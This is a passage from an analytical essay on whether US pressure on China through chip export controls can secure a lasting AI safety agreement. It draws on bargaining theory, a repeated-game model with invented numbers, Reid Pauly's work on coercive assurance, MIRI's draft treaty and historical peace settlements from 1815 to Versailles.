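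Anthropic also wants a lead for a reason that doesn't depend on China agreeing to anything. In a close race, companies may release models sooner and test them less, and governments may put off regulation for fear of falling behind. A comfortable lead would give American developers time to be careful, but Chinese developers would be further behind and might cut more corners to catch up. Anthropic's own figures suggest that this risk matters. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results by 2025, and US government testers found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8 percent for American models.

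Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would profit from the policy it recommends. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of the ChinAI newsletter, accuses the company of ignoring evidence against its beliefs.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the boldest version of the claim on the day Anthropic published its paper. He told CNBC that the two governments could discuss AI because "we are in the lead", and that he doubted the same talks would happen if China were that far ahead (Avcioglu, 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*). This may explain Washington's willingness to talk better than Beijing's, since McGuire says the Chinese government had long sought such a dialogue. The United States was also easing some of its pressure at the time. Reuters reported that Washington had cleared around ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, Nvidia's second most powerful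 chip (carried by AsiaOne, *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*).

The two governments agreed on their incident channel in September, when the American lead was still less than 18 months. By November Bessent also expected them to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). McGuire could reply that he was writing about binding limits, not warnings or shared tests.

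In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang rely on a different kind of pressure, in which each power deters its rivals from bidding for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage their AI projects.

### Why a weaker rival concedes more, and why that may not last

McGuire's argument rests on a basic idea in bargaining theory. Nobody has a reason to accept an agreement that leaves them worse off than having no agreement. If pressure makes having no agreement worse for the rival, the rival should settle for less.

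To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that having no agreement is normally worth 45 a year to China, so it turns down an offer worth 30. Tighter controls then reduce the value of no agreement to 20. The same offer is now worth 10 more than no agreement, so China accepts it. Provocation could still prevent the deal if giving way under pressure harmed Chinese leaders' reputations by the equivalent of more than 10.

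Now suppose that Chinese factories learn to make better chips and the value to China of having no agreement climbs back to 45. The agreement still gives China 30, so it would gain 15 a year by leaving, even if it felt no resentment.

Political scientists call this a commitment problem. James Fearon showed in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that two states can fight even though both would prefer a bargain, because a state that is growing stronger can't bind itself not to use its strength later. Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), attributed the problem to large, rapid shifts in power. Both were explaining wars, but a safety agreement with a recovering rival faces the same problem.

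A rival that expects to recover may plan for its recovery from the start. For example, China might recover two years into an agreement meant to last ten, and lose nothing by leaving.

| China's choice | First two years | Next eight years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse to sign | 2 × 20 = 40 | 8 × 45 = 360 | 400 |
| Sign and comply throughout | 2 × 30 = 60 | 8 × 30 = 240 | 300 |
| Sign, then leave after recovering | 2 × 30 = 60 | 8 × 45 = 360 | 420 |

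China does best by signing while it is weak and leaving once it is strong. If it expected to stay weak for all ten years, refusing would be worth only 200 and complying 300, so it would sign and stay. This supports McGuire's emphasis on whether China believes it can catch up. It also means the American lead on the day of signing matters less than the lead both sides expect several years later.

The table assumes that the agreement does not slow China's recovery. A strict compute cap might slow it, which would make leaving less rewarding. But China would foresee this and want terms worth at least 40 a year before giving up a future worth 400.

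### Whether the United States can keep the gap open

The simplest solution is to prevent the recovery. McGuire and Anthropic think the United States can do this if it enforces its controls properly. Their critics argue that the controls speed up the recovery by pushing China to build its own chip industry. Jensen Huang, who resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026, was the best-known of these critics. The research firm Rhodium Group explains in *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) that he wanted to keep China dependent on American chips.

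Some evidence supports his side. The newsletter AI Central argues that Chinese planners learned from years of on-and-off restrictions that Washington could cut off their chips at any time. China launched a $47.5 billion semiconductor fund in May 2024, so it had already committed the money when the United States loosened its rules in January 2026. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* adds that the shortage pushed Chinese firms to get more out of each chip, though it accepts that the controls gave the United States more time.

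Anthropic points out that China began its big chip programmes, including the Made in China 2025 strategy, years before the October 2022 controls. The controls may still have added money and urgency.

Chinese chip production remained far behind in 2026. Anthropic cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's plans in which Huawei produces 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent as much in 2027. Chinese manufacturers also lack the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and they can't make enough of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. The Hudson Institute, a think tank, ranks Huawei's newest AI chip behind an Nvidia chip from 2022. Anthropic and Hudson both favour strict controls, but Rhodium's analysts reach a similar judgement in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), where they rate the rich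 democracies as dominant in semiconductors.

However, they rate the two sides' AI models as level. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* estimates that the United States has about 16 times China's AI computing power, while the best Chinese models trail by only six and a half months. The gap is this small partly because Chinese developers still use American technology. The White House says that Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on banned American chips in Thailand, with data taken from American laboratories. McGuire concluded in *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026) that China was becoming more reliant on American technology, even as it kept pace.

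This dependence suggests that better enforcement would hurt, but perhaps less than McGuire expects. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese models would be 13 or 14 months behind American ones, instead of six or seven, if their developers could no longer follow American work closely. That is still well short of 18 months. Chip controls also would not prevent much of this following, because a developer can learn from published research or adopt a method that an American laboratory has already shown to work.

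Rhodium projected how the gap in computing power might change if the United States strictly enforced its controls, and if it instead made deals that let Chinese firms rent American chips through American cloud companies. The figures show how many times more computing power the United States would have than Chinese firms could use.

| American policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | 2030, if it grows fast |
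|---|---|---|---|
| Strict controls | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |
| Deals on access | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |

Strict controls leave a wider gap whether Chinese chipmaking grows quickly or slowly. But if Huang is right, strict controls cause the fast growth, and access to American chips would have kept it slow. Both policies would then end with a fivefold gap in 2030, and the extra pressure would have widened the gap for only a few years. Those years might be valuable if AI advances quickly, but they are a poor basis for a long agreement, because China would sign it when the gap was twelvefold and reconsider it when the gap was fivefold.

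The United States also probably would not keep up the pressure. Rhodium thinks a muddle between the two policies is most likely. It cites reports that the Commerce Department paused an investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of supplying American computing power to Chinese customers, after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the Bureau of Industry and Security. The department blacklisted Megaspeed only in late November, after the affair became a public scandal.

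China can apply pressure too. According to GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate*, Chinese retaliation in the 2025 trade war made Trump back down. Goujon and colleagues rate China as dominant in critical raw materials. If Beijing can also make failing to reach a deal worse for Washington, the same bargaining logic implies that Washington will make concessions.

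### Enforcing the agreement or improving its terms

McGuire could accept that China will recover, and could rely on punishment to hold it to the agreement. In the invented example, China gains 15 a year by breaking the terms, so the expected punishment must be at least 15. If the United States would catch half of all violations, the penalty has to be 30. If it would catch one in five, the penalty has to be 75, which is more than the whole value of China's position without an agreement.

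The penalties would also weaken as China recovered, because a chip embargo deters a country much less once it can make its own chips. China would therefore have most to gain from leaving just when the United States had least power to punish it. Better detection would help against secret cheating, but not against open withdrawal.

The United States could instead improve the terms as China grew stronger, raising their value from 30 to above 45 so that China had a reason to stay. But China would have to believe from the beginning that a future American government would reward it for succeeding in chips, and it would have an incentive to build up its industry to get the reward. Writing the increases into the agreement would make them easier to believe. For instance, a compute cap could rise each year until both countries faced the same limit.

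That would give up the lead McGuire wants to preserve. Yet by his own account, nearly every treaty between Washington and Moscow that limited strategic weapons came when the two were roughly equal, and kept them that way.

### What the lead is for

The essayist Gwern Branwen asks supporters of an AI race what they would do after winning it. In *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, he imagines that the United States builds human-level AI a year or two before China, which then starts a crash programme. The United States could try to cripple that programme by hacking or air strikes, share its technology to appease China, or enjoy a year of rapid growth and wait. He doubts that governments would carry out the drastic options and thinks they would probably settle for an easier stopgap.

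In a related criticism, Mateusz, who wrote about the race for the research group Convergence Analysis, argues that a lead too small to let the United States impose its will would still improve its bargaining position, but that most advocates of racing don't say how they would use that advantage. McGuire does propose a use, which is to negotiate limits while China is weak. Under the assumptions of the invented example, those limits would last only until China recovered.

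In an early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that if the United States were two years ahead of China, it might use six months of that lead to make its own systems safe, though he admitted that this might not work. With a lead of eight months, the same pause would leave only two, which is one reason he wants strict controls. A pause may reduce the lead by less than its full length, because ChinaTalk's later analysis finds that Chinese developers also slow down when they have fewer new American models to learn from. Still, any part of the lead that the United States uses for caution is no longer available for holding China to an agreement.

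Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called for slower progress at the frontier of AI. *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that he thought pacing AI worldwide would require China's cooperation. But he also wanted Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and the machines to make them, according to Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026). The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Kendra Schaefer, who follows Chinese technology policy for the consultancy Trivium, says in *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that Beijing takes AI risks seriously but won't accept that China's own progress is the problem.

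That reaction doesn't refute McGuire, who expects China to refuse limits while it is only months behind. A refusal from a China 18 or 24 months behind would be strong evidence against his view, unless its leaders still expected to catch up. He doesn't say how large a lead would make them give up that hope, so his supporters could always respond to a refusal by calling for more pressure.

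## The view that penalties must be conditional and removable

A refusal may also have a cause that more pressure can't remove. China might turn down a limit on AI because it expects the chip controls to stay whatever it signs, and tighter controls would only reinforce that expectation. On the third view, the most important feature of a penalty is whether the rival can escape it by complying, rather than how much it hurts.

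The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in the 1960s that if a gunman says "one more step and I shoot", his victim has a reason to stop only if she believes he won't shoot her anyway. Reid Pauly has turned this into a theory of why threats fail. He applied it to the bargaining over Iran's nuclear programme in *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (2024), and added South Africa, Iraq and Libya in *The Art of Coercion* (2025).

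American threats have worked only 18, 29 or 31 percent of the time, depending on the count, although few governments doubt that the United States can carry them out. Pauly thinks many targets believed the threats but expected to be punished even if they complied, whereas the usual explanation is that they suspected a bluff or thought they could bear the punishment. American planners seem to give little thought to targets' expectation of being punished anyway. In the National Security Strategy documents that US governments have published since 1987, Pauly found on average thirteen times as many threats as assurances.

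### The assurance dilemma

In a coercive assurance, the stronger side makes a narrow promise, without claiming to wish the rival well or offering to pay for its cooperation.

The assurance dilemma arises partly from power itself. The more powerful a state is, the clearer it is that it can punish a rival, but the less there is to stop it from punishing one that has already given in. A leader who enlists others to strengthen a threat faces a similar problem. A president who wanted China to take chip controls more seriously could ask Congress to write them into law. China would then have more to fear, but the president could no longer lift the controls alone. In 2017, Congress restricted the president's power to lift sanctions on Russia over election interference.

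Punishing a rival that has complied looks wasteful, since sanctions also hurt the state that imposes them. Some coercers do it because they were never sincere. They may have wanted a war and used the talks as cover, or wanted to make an example of someone. In 1975 Cambodia seized an American ship, the *Mayaguez*, and Henry Kissinger called for air strikes even after securing the crew's release, to show other potential hostage-takers what to expect.

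Pauly also describes how a sincere coercer can end up punishing compliance. It may be using the same punishment for several complaints. In the 1970s and 1980s South Africa's leaders believed that giving way on nuclear weapons would bring no relief from sanctions, because foreign governments were also demanding an end to apartheid. A coercer can also lose control of its partners. In 1757 the French general Montcalm accepted the surrender of a British fort and let the garrison leave, but his Native allies, who had come for plunder, attacked the retreating column. Finally, the concession itself can give the coercer new information, as when a government admits to one secret programme and its adversary concludes that there may be others.

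Pauly's remedies are to attach a separate punishment to each demand, show that no partner can overrule the deal, and tell the rival what the coercer already knows, so that a confession reveals nothing new.

The first two remedies would be hard to apply to AI. American officials complain about Chinese military uses of AI, chip smuggling and distillation, and Beijing can't tell whether settling any one of these would bring more chips. The timing of the November chip rule also gave Chinese officials reason to doubt that a promise from the president would restrain the rest of his government. The third remedy looks more practical. If American analysts had already noticed a failure in a Chinese model, they could say so privately through the new incident channel before asking for a report. The Chinese laboratory would then reveal less by confirming the failure.

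Pauly counts 21 attempts to stop nuclear weapons programmes by threatening sanctions or force, 15 of which won at least some concession. Some of those concessions were temporary, and he doesn't treat the success rate as support for his theory. He relies instead on what leaders said in private at different points in the same dispute, and finds that they gave way after coming to trust the assurance more, not when the threat grew. Following one dispute over time is better than comparing countries that differ in many ways, although a historian who already knows that a leader gave in may find signs of trust more easily. Iran is a difficult case for his theory because it scaled back its weapons work in 2003 without any attempt to assure it, though Pauly counts this as only a partial concession.

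He doesn't claim that severity is irrelevant, either. A state that faces a terrible punishment will accept a less reliable promise, because defiance would hurt it more. It won't accept a worthless promise, since it would then be punished whether or not it complied.

### An experiment on power and restraint

Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021), tested whether power makes such promises less believable. In March 2018 they gave a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans a story set in 2025. In the story, China demands that the United States recognise its claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. China's leader says he looks forward to peaceful relations, but if the United States refuses, China will harass American forces in the East China Sea.

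The researchers varied two details at random. They told some respondents that China had military superiority in the region, and others that the United States did. They told everyone that China had settled a similar dispute in 2020 by dividing the Paracel Islands with Vietnam. In one version China had kept to that deal ever since, and in the other it had pressed Vietnam for more.

Respondents then judged how likely China was to carry out its threat if Washington refused, and how likely it was to challenge American forces even if it got the islands. They also chose a response, from accepting the demand to rejecting it at all costs. The table shows how much each detail changed the average answer, after adjusting for factors such as respondents' party, age and education.

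| | China is stronger | China kept its deal with Vietnam |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in China's threat (5-point scale) | +0.45 | No clear effect |
| Belief in China's assurance (5-point scale) | −0.21 | +0.35 |
| Willingness to resist (4-point scale) | −0.20 | −0.25 |

Greater Chinese power weakened the assurance, as Pauly's theory predicts, but it strengthened the threat by about twice as much, so on balance respondents became less willing to resist. McGuire could cite that result in favour of a bigger American lead. A record of restraint made the assurance more believable without weakening the threat, and it made respondents about 13 percent less willing to resist. So a powerful state can make its promises more believable by keeping them, without first becoming weaker.

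Cebul and colleagues suspect that more power would backfire when the target already takes the threat seriously, because it would add little to the threat and still damage the assurance. Their typical respondent saw only an even chance that China would carry out its threat. China has much less reason to doubt American chip controls, which are already in force, so it may be closer to the point where extra pressure backfires, though the experiment didn't test this.

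The study also concerned a promise to make no further demands. A promise to lift a penalty that is already doing harm may be harder to believe, because the stronger side has to act to keep that promise. The respondents were also members of the public. The researchers expect officials to think harder about a rival's next move. If so, assurances might matter more to officials.

### A repeated game

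A simple game with invented numbers helps separate the three views. Suppose a rival has signed a safety agreement and decides each year whether to keep it. Complying is worth 3 a year to the rival, minus a standing burden *t*, such as an embargo that continues regardless. Secret cheating is worth 5 a year, but each year the stronger side has a 0.2 chance of catching the rival, which then gets 1 a year forever. The rival values each year 0.9 times as much as the one before.

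Complying for ever is worth (3 − *t*) / (1 − 0.9), which is 30 without a burden and 20 if *t* is 1.

For cheating, a payoff of 1 a year for ever is worth 10, so the value *V* satisfies:

*V* = 5 + 0.9 × (0.8 × *V* + 0.2 × 10)

This gives *V* = (5 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 10) / (1 − 0.9 × 0.8), or about 24.3. The rival therefore complies if there is no burden and cheats if the burden is 1. It switches at a burden of about 0.57.

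| Case | Complying | Cheating | Better choice | View it favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No burden | 30 | 24.3 | Comply | Starting point |
| Burden of 1 | 20 | 24.3 | Cheat | Conditional penalties |
| Burden of 1, chance of capture 0.5 | 20 | 17.3 | Comply | Pressure, if it improves detection |
| Burden of 1, cheating pays 3.5 | 20 | 18.9 | Comply | Pressure |
| Same, but resentment adds 0.5 to cheating | 20 | 20.7 | Cheat | Lasting grievance |
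| No burden, capture leaves the rival with 0 | 30 | 17.9 | Comply | Conditional penalties |
| No burden, 10% yearly risk of punishment regardless | 20.5 | 21.4 | Cheat | Conditional penalties |

The burden leads a complying party to cheat even if it feels no resentment. This also lends some support to the first view, whose strongest version doesn't depend on resentment either.

Better detection can restore compliance despite the burden, once the yearly chance of being caught exceeds one in three. This would support McGuire's argument if a bigger American lead made cheating easier to detect, as he expects. But inspectors could detect cheating just as well without an embargo.

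The fourth case is the most favorable to pressure. A country short of chips can't do much with a secret training run, so an embargo may reduce the gain from cheating by more than it reduces the value of complying. But if resentment makes each year of successful cheating worth an extra 0.5, the rival cheats again. Resentment matters here only because the choice was already close. With no burden, and with cheating back at its original 5, the same resentment would raise the value of cheating to 26.1 and the rival would still comply.

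The best support for the third view comes from comparing two ways of using the same amount of harm. If the stronger side takes 1 a year from a compliant rival, the rival cheats. If it instead adds that harm to the punishment for cheating, complying is worth 30 and cheating only 17.9, so the rival complies.

In the last case, there is no standing burden, but the rival sees a 10 percent chance each year that the stronger side will impose the permanent punishment whether or not the rival cheats. This failure of assurance makes cheating the better choice. The rival will tolerate a chance of at most about 7 percent a year, or about 14 percent if the punishment is harsher and leaves it with nothing. The higher limit fits Pauly's point that severity can make up for some doubt.

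The second case assumes that the rival escapes the burden by cheating, which a critic could fairly dispute. Chip controls may well hurt a cheat as much as an honest rival. If an embargo took 1 a year from the rival in every situation, even after it was caught cheating, both values would fall by 10 and complying would still win, by 20 to 14.3. But if the embargo is also the main punishment available, getting caught can't leave the rival any worse off than before. Cheating then yields 4 a year until the rival is caught and 1 a year afterwards. That is worth 20.7, compared with 20 for complying, so the rival cheats. A standing burden is therefore most dangerous when the stronger side has already imposed the penalty it would need to threaten.

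Penalties can also be lifted too soon to deter cheating. In the game so far, a side caught cheating never regains the benefits of the agreement. Suppose instead that the stronger side restores them in full after a period of punishment. If that period is five years, cheating until caught and then complying is worth 31.9, more than the 30 from complying all along. The punishment must last eight years to make complying all along the better choice. Supporters of the third view therefore have to say what counts as a return to compliance. They could require several years of clean inspections before relief, and announce the requirement when the agreement is signed.

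### What AI proposals do about penalties

Most proposals for an AI agreement barely cover penalties. The fullest treatment is in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that thinks artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task, could kill everyone. The draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ calculations and require countries to put every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips under monitoring.

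The United States and China would lead the agreement and accept the same limits, even though the United States would give up its lead. China would also get relief for joining. Members could normally sell AI chips to one another, so most of the American embargo on chips would have to end. But selling chip-making machines would require the agreement of the whole Executive Council, which would at first consist of the United States and China, so Washington could keep blocking those sales.

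Other countries would have less say, since the Council could amend the treaty without their consent. Any country outside the treaty would normally be unable to buy AI chips or the machines to make them. This penalty is conditional and removable, since a country can end it by joining. Leaving is much harder, because a member must give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment. Even then, other countries could use force against it if they had credible evidence that it was working towards superintelligence. A government that doubts the Council's good faith might therefore prefer never to join.

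If the Council finds that a member has broken the rules, it can order extra monitoring, make the member give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres. Scher and colleagues' draft requires the attacker to publish its conditions for stopping and to stop once the threat has gone, and forbids it to use the attack to change the other country's government. The article that authorises sanctions has no such conditions, although sanctions are far more likely than attacks. The same conditions could easily be extended to sanctions.

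Enforcement between the two leading members is a bigger difficulty. A surprise inspection needs the consent of the whole Council, so the United States or China could refuse one at its own sites. Each would have to rely on monitoring, informants and its own spies to catch the other.

Brundage and Werner (2025) sketch a much looser arrangement in *America First Meets Safety First*. They think export controls have slowed China but can only delay its development of very powerful AI. They want the United States to tell China that it doesn't intend to use AI to undermine Communist Party rule, and want the two countries to work together on guardrails against catastrophic accidents and misuse. Each country would make commitments that the other could check, probably by tracking the use of computing power.

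The obligations would therefore be mutual. But Brundage and Werner don't say what would happen to a country that broke them, so their proposal has no penalty that could be conditional or removable. They also don't propose lifting the chip controls in return for compliance. They want cooperation alongside "vigorous competition", and China could keep every commitment and still face the same controls. The promise they recommend is closer to general reassurance than to coercive assurance. It might still help, because a government that fears for its survival may take fewer safety precautions than one that feels secure. But it would do little to stop a government that already felt secure and wanted the benefits of cheating.

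Patell and Guest (2026) worry about a more extreme case, in which countries expect the United States to gain overwhelming power through AI and one of them might attack before that happens. Their paper, *Demonstrating Restraint*, examines how the United States could show in advance that it wouldn't use such power to threaten another country's survival.

Under the paper's proposal, the United States, as the leader, would restrain itself to avoid a war rather than to reward compliance. China would not have to accept limits in return. The United States would also want its restraint to be hard to remove, because a promise that the president could cancel at any time would reassure nobody. Some of the paper's measures would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to threaten a rival's survival, even if it later wanted to.

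This kind of restraint could support an agreement, but it can't replace relief from penalties, because the promise covers only threats to a country's existence. Chinese officials could fully believe the promise and still expect the chip controls to be permanent.

### Leaders can't bind their successors

The obvious objection is that governments change. A president can lift an embargo in return for Chinese limits on AI, and the next president can reimpose it. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem. Formal theories of signalling usually assume that a state's intentions stay the same, but leaders are replaced or change their minds. An American government that sincerely promises restraint today might also change its mind if AI later made it much stronger than everyone else.

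Cebul and colleagues give the example of Otto von Bismarck, who worked to give Germany a reputation for restraint after defeating Austria and France. This helped for a time to prevent an alliance between France and Russia, but his successors undermined that reputation.

American chip policy suggests that the problem can arise without a change of government. The Trump administration loosened the controls in January 2026 and tightened them in November, and a Chinese planner would learn little from either decision about the rules for 2030.

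Pauly answers that promises don't need to be perfect. A government under sanctions cares first about whether relief will arrive, and then about how long it will last. Five years of relief may be worth having even if sanctions might return in the sixth. Libya took this kind of gamble in 2003, eight years before American and British air power helped to topple its leader. Pauly's argument explains why a state would sign an agreement better than it explains why the state would keep complying as an American election approached. The rival in the invented game will tolerate a 7 percent yearly risk of undeserved punishment, or roughly one chance in four over a presidential term, which is less risk than recent American elections have posed.

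Cebul and colleagues cite research which found that a reputation can carry over from one administration to the next, but is more likely to attach to the leader personally when the leader dominates the policy. That is discouraging for chip controls, because so much has depended on Trump's own dealings with Xi. A long record of small promises kept by several presidents would be more persuasive, but would take years to build.

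Another answer is to make the promise harder to break. The usual method is a public commitment, but Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking his word to an adversary, particularly if the country seemed to gain from it. Physical arrangements may work better, because a later president can stop new chip sales but can't easily take back the chips already in Chinese data centres. Scher and colleagues mention a more drastic option, which they left out of their draft, in which the United States and China could each permanently shut down the other's AI chips. A future president who considered cheating China would know that China could respond in kind.

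This fits Pauly's observation that promises between equals are easier to believe, because each side can punish the other for breaking them. It also shows that a believable assurance could require the United States to give China some power to hurt it, but people who favour pressure want a lead precisely so that China has no such power.

Patell and Guest add that an assurance may not need to last forever. If China expects to catch up eventually, it needs protection only until then. A temporary assurance works well enough for preventing a war, but less well for an agreement that limits AI, because China might leave the agreement once it caught up.

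China's leaders can't bind their successors either, so the United States has a reason not to grant all the relief at once. It could release a fixed number of chips each year after inspectors confirmed that China had kept to the limits. If either government backed out, the other would lose a year's cooperation instead of ten.

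## Whether harsh peace settlements fail sooner

The victors of Waterloo tried something close to this staged relief in 1815. They occupied part of France and charged it for the war, but agreed to review the occupation after three years. Peace settlements provide the longest record of what happens after one side imposes harsh terms on another. Much of the popular belief that such terms cause later trouble comes from the 1919 Treaty of Versailles.

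### Four settlements

The allies were lenient at first. In May 1814 they let France keep its borders of 1792, demanded no reparations and stationed no troops there. Ten months later Napoleon returned from exile, and much of the French army joined him. After Waterloo the allies imposed a harsher treaty, under which France lost several border districts, had to pay 700 million francs over five years and had to feed and house 150,000 foreign troops. *Making the French Pay* (Eugene White, 2001) puts the full cost, including occupation expenses and private claims, at nearly 1.9 billion francs, about a fifth of a year's national output.

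France paid the indemnity by borrowing through British and Dutch banks. The allies cut the occupying army by a fifth in 1817 and withdrew the rest in November 1818, two years early. At the Congress of Aix-la-Chapelle that year, they admitted France to their regular consultations but secretly renewed their alliance against it. In 1823 France invaded Spain to restore the Spanish king, with the approval of Austria, Prussia and Russia. Christine Haynes's history of the occupation, *Our Friends the Enemies* (2018), describes the three years of occupation as a time of reconciliation as well as friction.

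The harsher treaty lasted, while the lenient treaty of 1814 did not. Napoleon's exile on an island close to Italy explains more of that failure than the treaty's terms do, but the case still counts against the view that generous terms are enough to keep the peace.

In 1871 the new German Empire charged France 5 billion francs, about a quarter of a year's output, and kept troops in France until it paid. France raised the money in two large bond issues and finished paying in September 1873, six months early. The troops left the same month. Germany also annexed Alsace and part of Lorraine, and it kept them after France had paid.

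| Settlement | Burden | End date | Enforcement | Readmission | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, 1815 | 700 million francs, occupation costs, border districts | Five years at most for money and troops | 150,000 troops at French expense | 1818 | Joint policy with the victors, and no war with any of them until 1854 |
| France, 1871 | 5 billion francs, Alsace and part of Lorraine | March 1874 for money, none for territory | Occupation until France paid | No formal exclusion, but no major ally until the 1890s | No war with Germany until 1914, but an alliance against it from 1894 |
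| Germany, 1919 | 132 billion gold marks on paper, 13% of its territory, all colonies | 15 years for occupation, none at first for money | Troops in the Rhineland, and in the Ruhr from 1923 | 1926 | Partial cooperation to 1929, repudiation from 1933, war in 1939 |
| Germany and Japan, 1945 | Full occupation, large territorial losses, dismantled factories | None | Military government | West Germany by 1955, Japan by 1956 | Lasting alliance with the Western victors |

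The total burden of a settlement doesn't predict the outcome. Whether the loser could see an end to the burden seems to matter more, and the settlement France accepted in 1871 included burdens of both kinds. The indemnity was slightly larger, relative to output, than what France was charged in 1815, but it soon stopped mattering. France also lost provinces, and this limited its policy for forty years because any government that openly gave up the claim to them would have risked its survival.

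Even so, France didn't go to war to recover the lost provinces. General Georges Boulanger came closer to power than any other politician campaigning for revenge, but his movement collapsed in 1889. John Keiger argues in *France and the Origins of the First World War* (1983) that the provinces had little to do with French decisions in 1914, when Germany declared war first. France even worked with Germany when both gained, as in 1884, when its government sided with Bismarck against Britain over Africa. The annexation seems to have ruled out friendship and an alliance, but not occasional cooperation. A permanent cap on a rival's computing power would resemble the annexation more than the indemnity, because compliance would never end it.

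### What Germany owed and what it paid

John Maynard Keynes represented the British Treasury at the Paris peace conference and resigned in protest in June 1919. In *The Economic Consequences of the Peace*, published that December, he argued that Germany's industry had kept much of prewar Europe prosperous. The treaty took Germany's merchant fleet, overseas investments and much of its coal and iron ore, and also required reparations, or payments for war damage. Keynes argued that Germany could pay only by exporting far more than it imported, and that the Allies would not want to buy that much. He predicted that if they deliberately impoverished central Europe, vengeance would follow soon.

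Keynes argued that the peace terms would cause hunger and unemployment, which would lead to revolution or reaction and then another war. Wounded pride plays a smaller part in his argument than later retellings suggest. Evidence that Germany could afford the payments therefore counts heavily against his theory, while showing that Germans felt humiliated doesn't confirm it.

The Treaty of Versailles did not set a total for German reparations. In May 1921 the Allies set it at 132 billion gold marks (valued at the prewar gold rate of about 20 to the pound) and divided the debt into three sets of bonds. The A and B bonds came to 50 billion. The C bonds made up the other 82 billion, but Germany would owe nothing on them until the Allies judged that it could afford to pay. Sally Marks, in *The Myths of Reparations* (1978), argues that Allied leaders never expected to collect the C bonds and included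 them to satisfy their own voters.

| | Billion gold marks |
|---|---|
| What Keynes expected the Allies to claim | 160 |
| What Keynes thought Germany could safely pay | 40 |
| Allied demand in 1921, on paper | 132 |
| The same demand without the C bonds | 50 |
| What Germany paid by 1932, by the usual estimate | About 20 |
| What Germany paid, by its own government's count | 67.7 |

The German count puts a much higher value on ceded property and delivered goods. By the usual estimate, Germany paid half of what Keynes had called safe. But even the smaller demand of 50 billion was about a year of Germany's prewar national income, making it roughly four times as heavy as the French indemnity of 1871.

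In *The Carthaginian Peace* (1946), the French economist Étienne Mantoux disputed Keynes's forecasts. Keynes had expected Europe's iron output to fall, but by 1929 it was 10 percent above its 1913 level. He had expected Germany to have no coal to spare, but it exported 35 million tons in 1926. He had thought Germans would save less than 2 billion marks a year, but in 1927 they saved an estimated 7.6 billion. Keynes had also doubted that Germany could pay 2 billion marks a year for decades. Mantoux calculated that Hitler spent about seven times that much each year on rearmament.

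The rearmament figure is weaker evidence of Germany's ability to pay reparations than it appears. Hitler paid German workers and firms in marks, but reparations required foreign currency, which Germany had to earn through exports or borrow. Economists call this the transfer problem, and Keynes and the Swedish economist Bertil Ohlin were still debating it in 1929. Hitler could also hold down wages and consumption in ways that an elected government could not. The comparison does show that German industry could produce a large surplus when the state insisted.

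The savings figures have a similar weakness, because American loans supported the German recovery of the later 1920s. Stephen Schuker, in *American "Reparations" to Germany* (1988), points out that Germany borrowed heavily from Americans while it was paying the Allies, and later defaulted on most of the debt. On this reading, American investors paid much of the reparations. This supports Mantoux's claim that the burden on Germans was bearable, but it also means that Germany's ability to keep paying without the loans was never tested.

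### Whether the Allies failed to enforce the treaty

Marks goes further than Mantoux. She thinks Germany could have paid considerably more by taxing its people as heavily as the victors taxed theirs, and that its governments chose not to. They paid when military force was imminent. In May 1921 the Allies gave Germany six days to accept their payment schedule, and threatened to send troops into the Ruhr, its main industrial region, if it refused. Germany accepted and paid the first billion marks that summer, then asked for a delay once the threat receded.

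In January 1923, after Germany fell behind on deliveries of timber and coal, France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr. The German government printed money to support workers who went on strike against the occupation, which turned severe inflation into hyperinflation, and it gave up this resistance in September. Britain and the United States then pressed for a new arrangement. Under the Dawes Plan of 1924, payments started at 1 billion marks a year and rose as Germany recovered, an American-led loan helped Germany start paying, and France lost most of its freedom to punish a default alone. Germany made its payments under the plan.

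Marks treats the Dawes Plan as the point when the victors gave up on enforcement. Supporters of conditional penalties could argue from the same events that the heavy, open-ended demand produced three years of evasion and crisis, while smaller and clearer obligations produced five years of payment. A supporter of pressure could answer that Germany accepted the Dawes Plan only because France had shown it would respond to refusal with occupation. The events fit all three readings because the occupation, the lower payments and the loan came within two years of each other.

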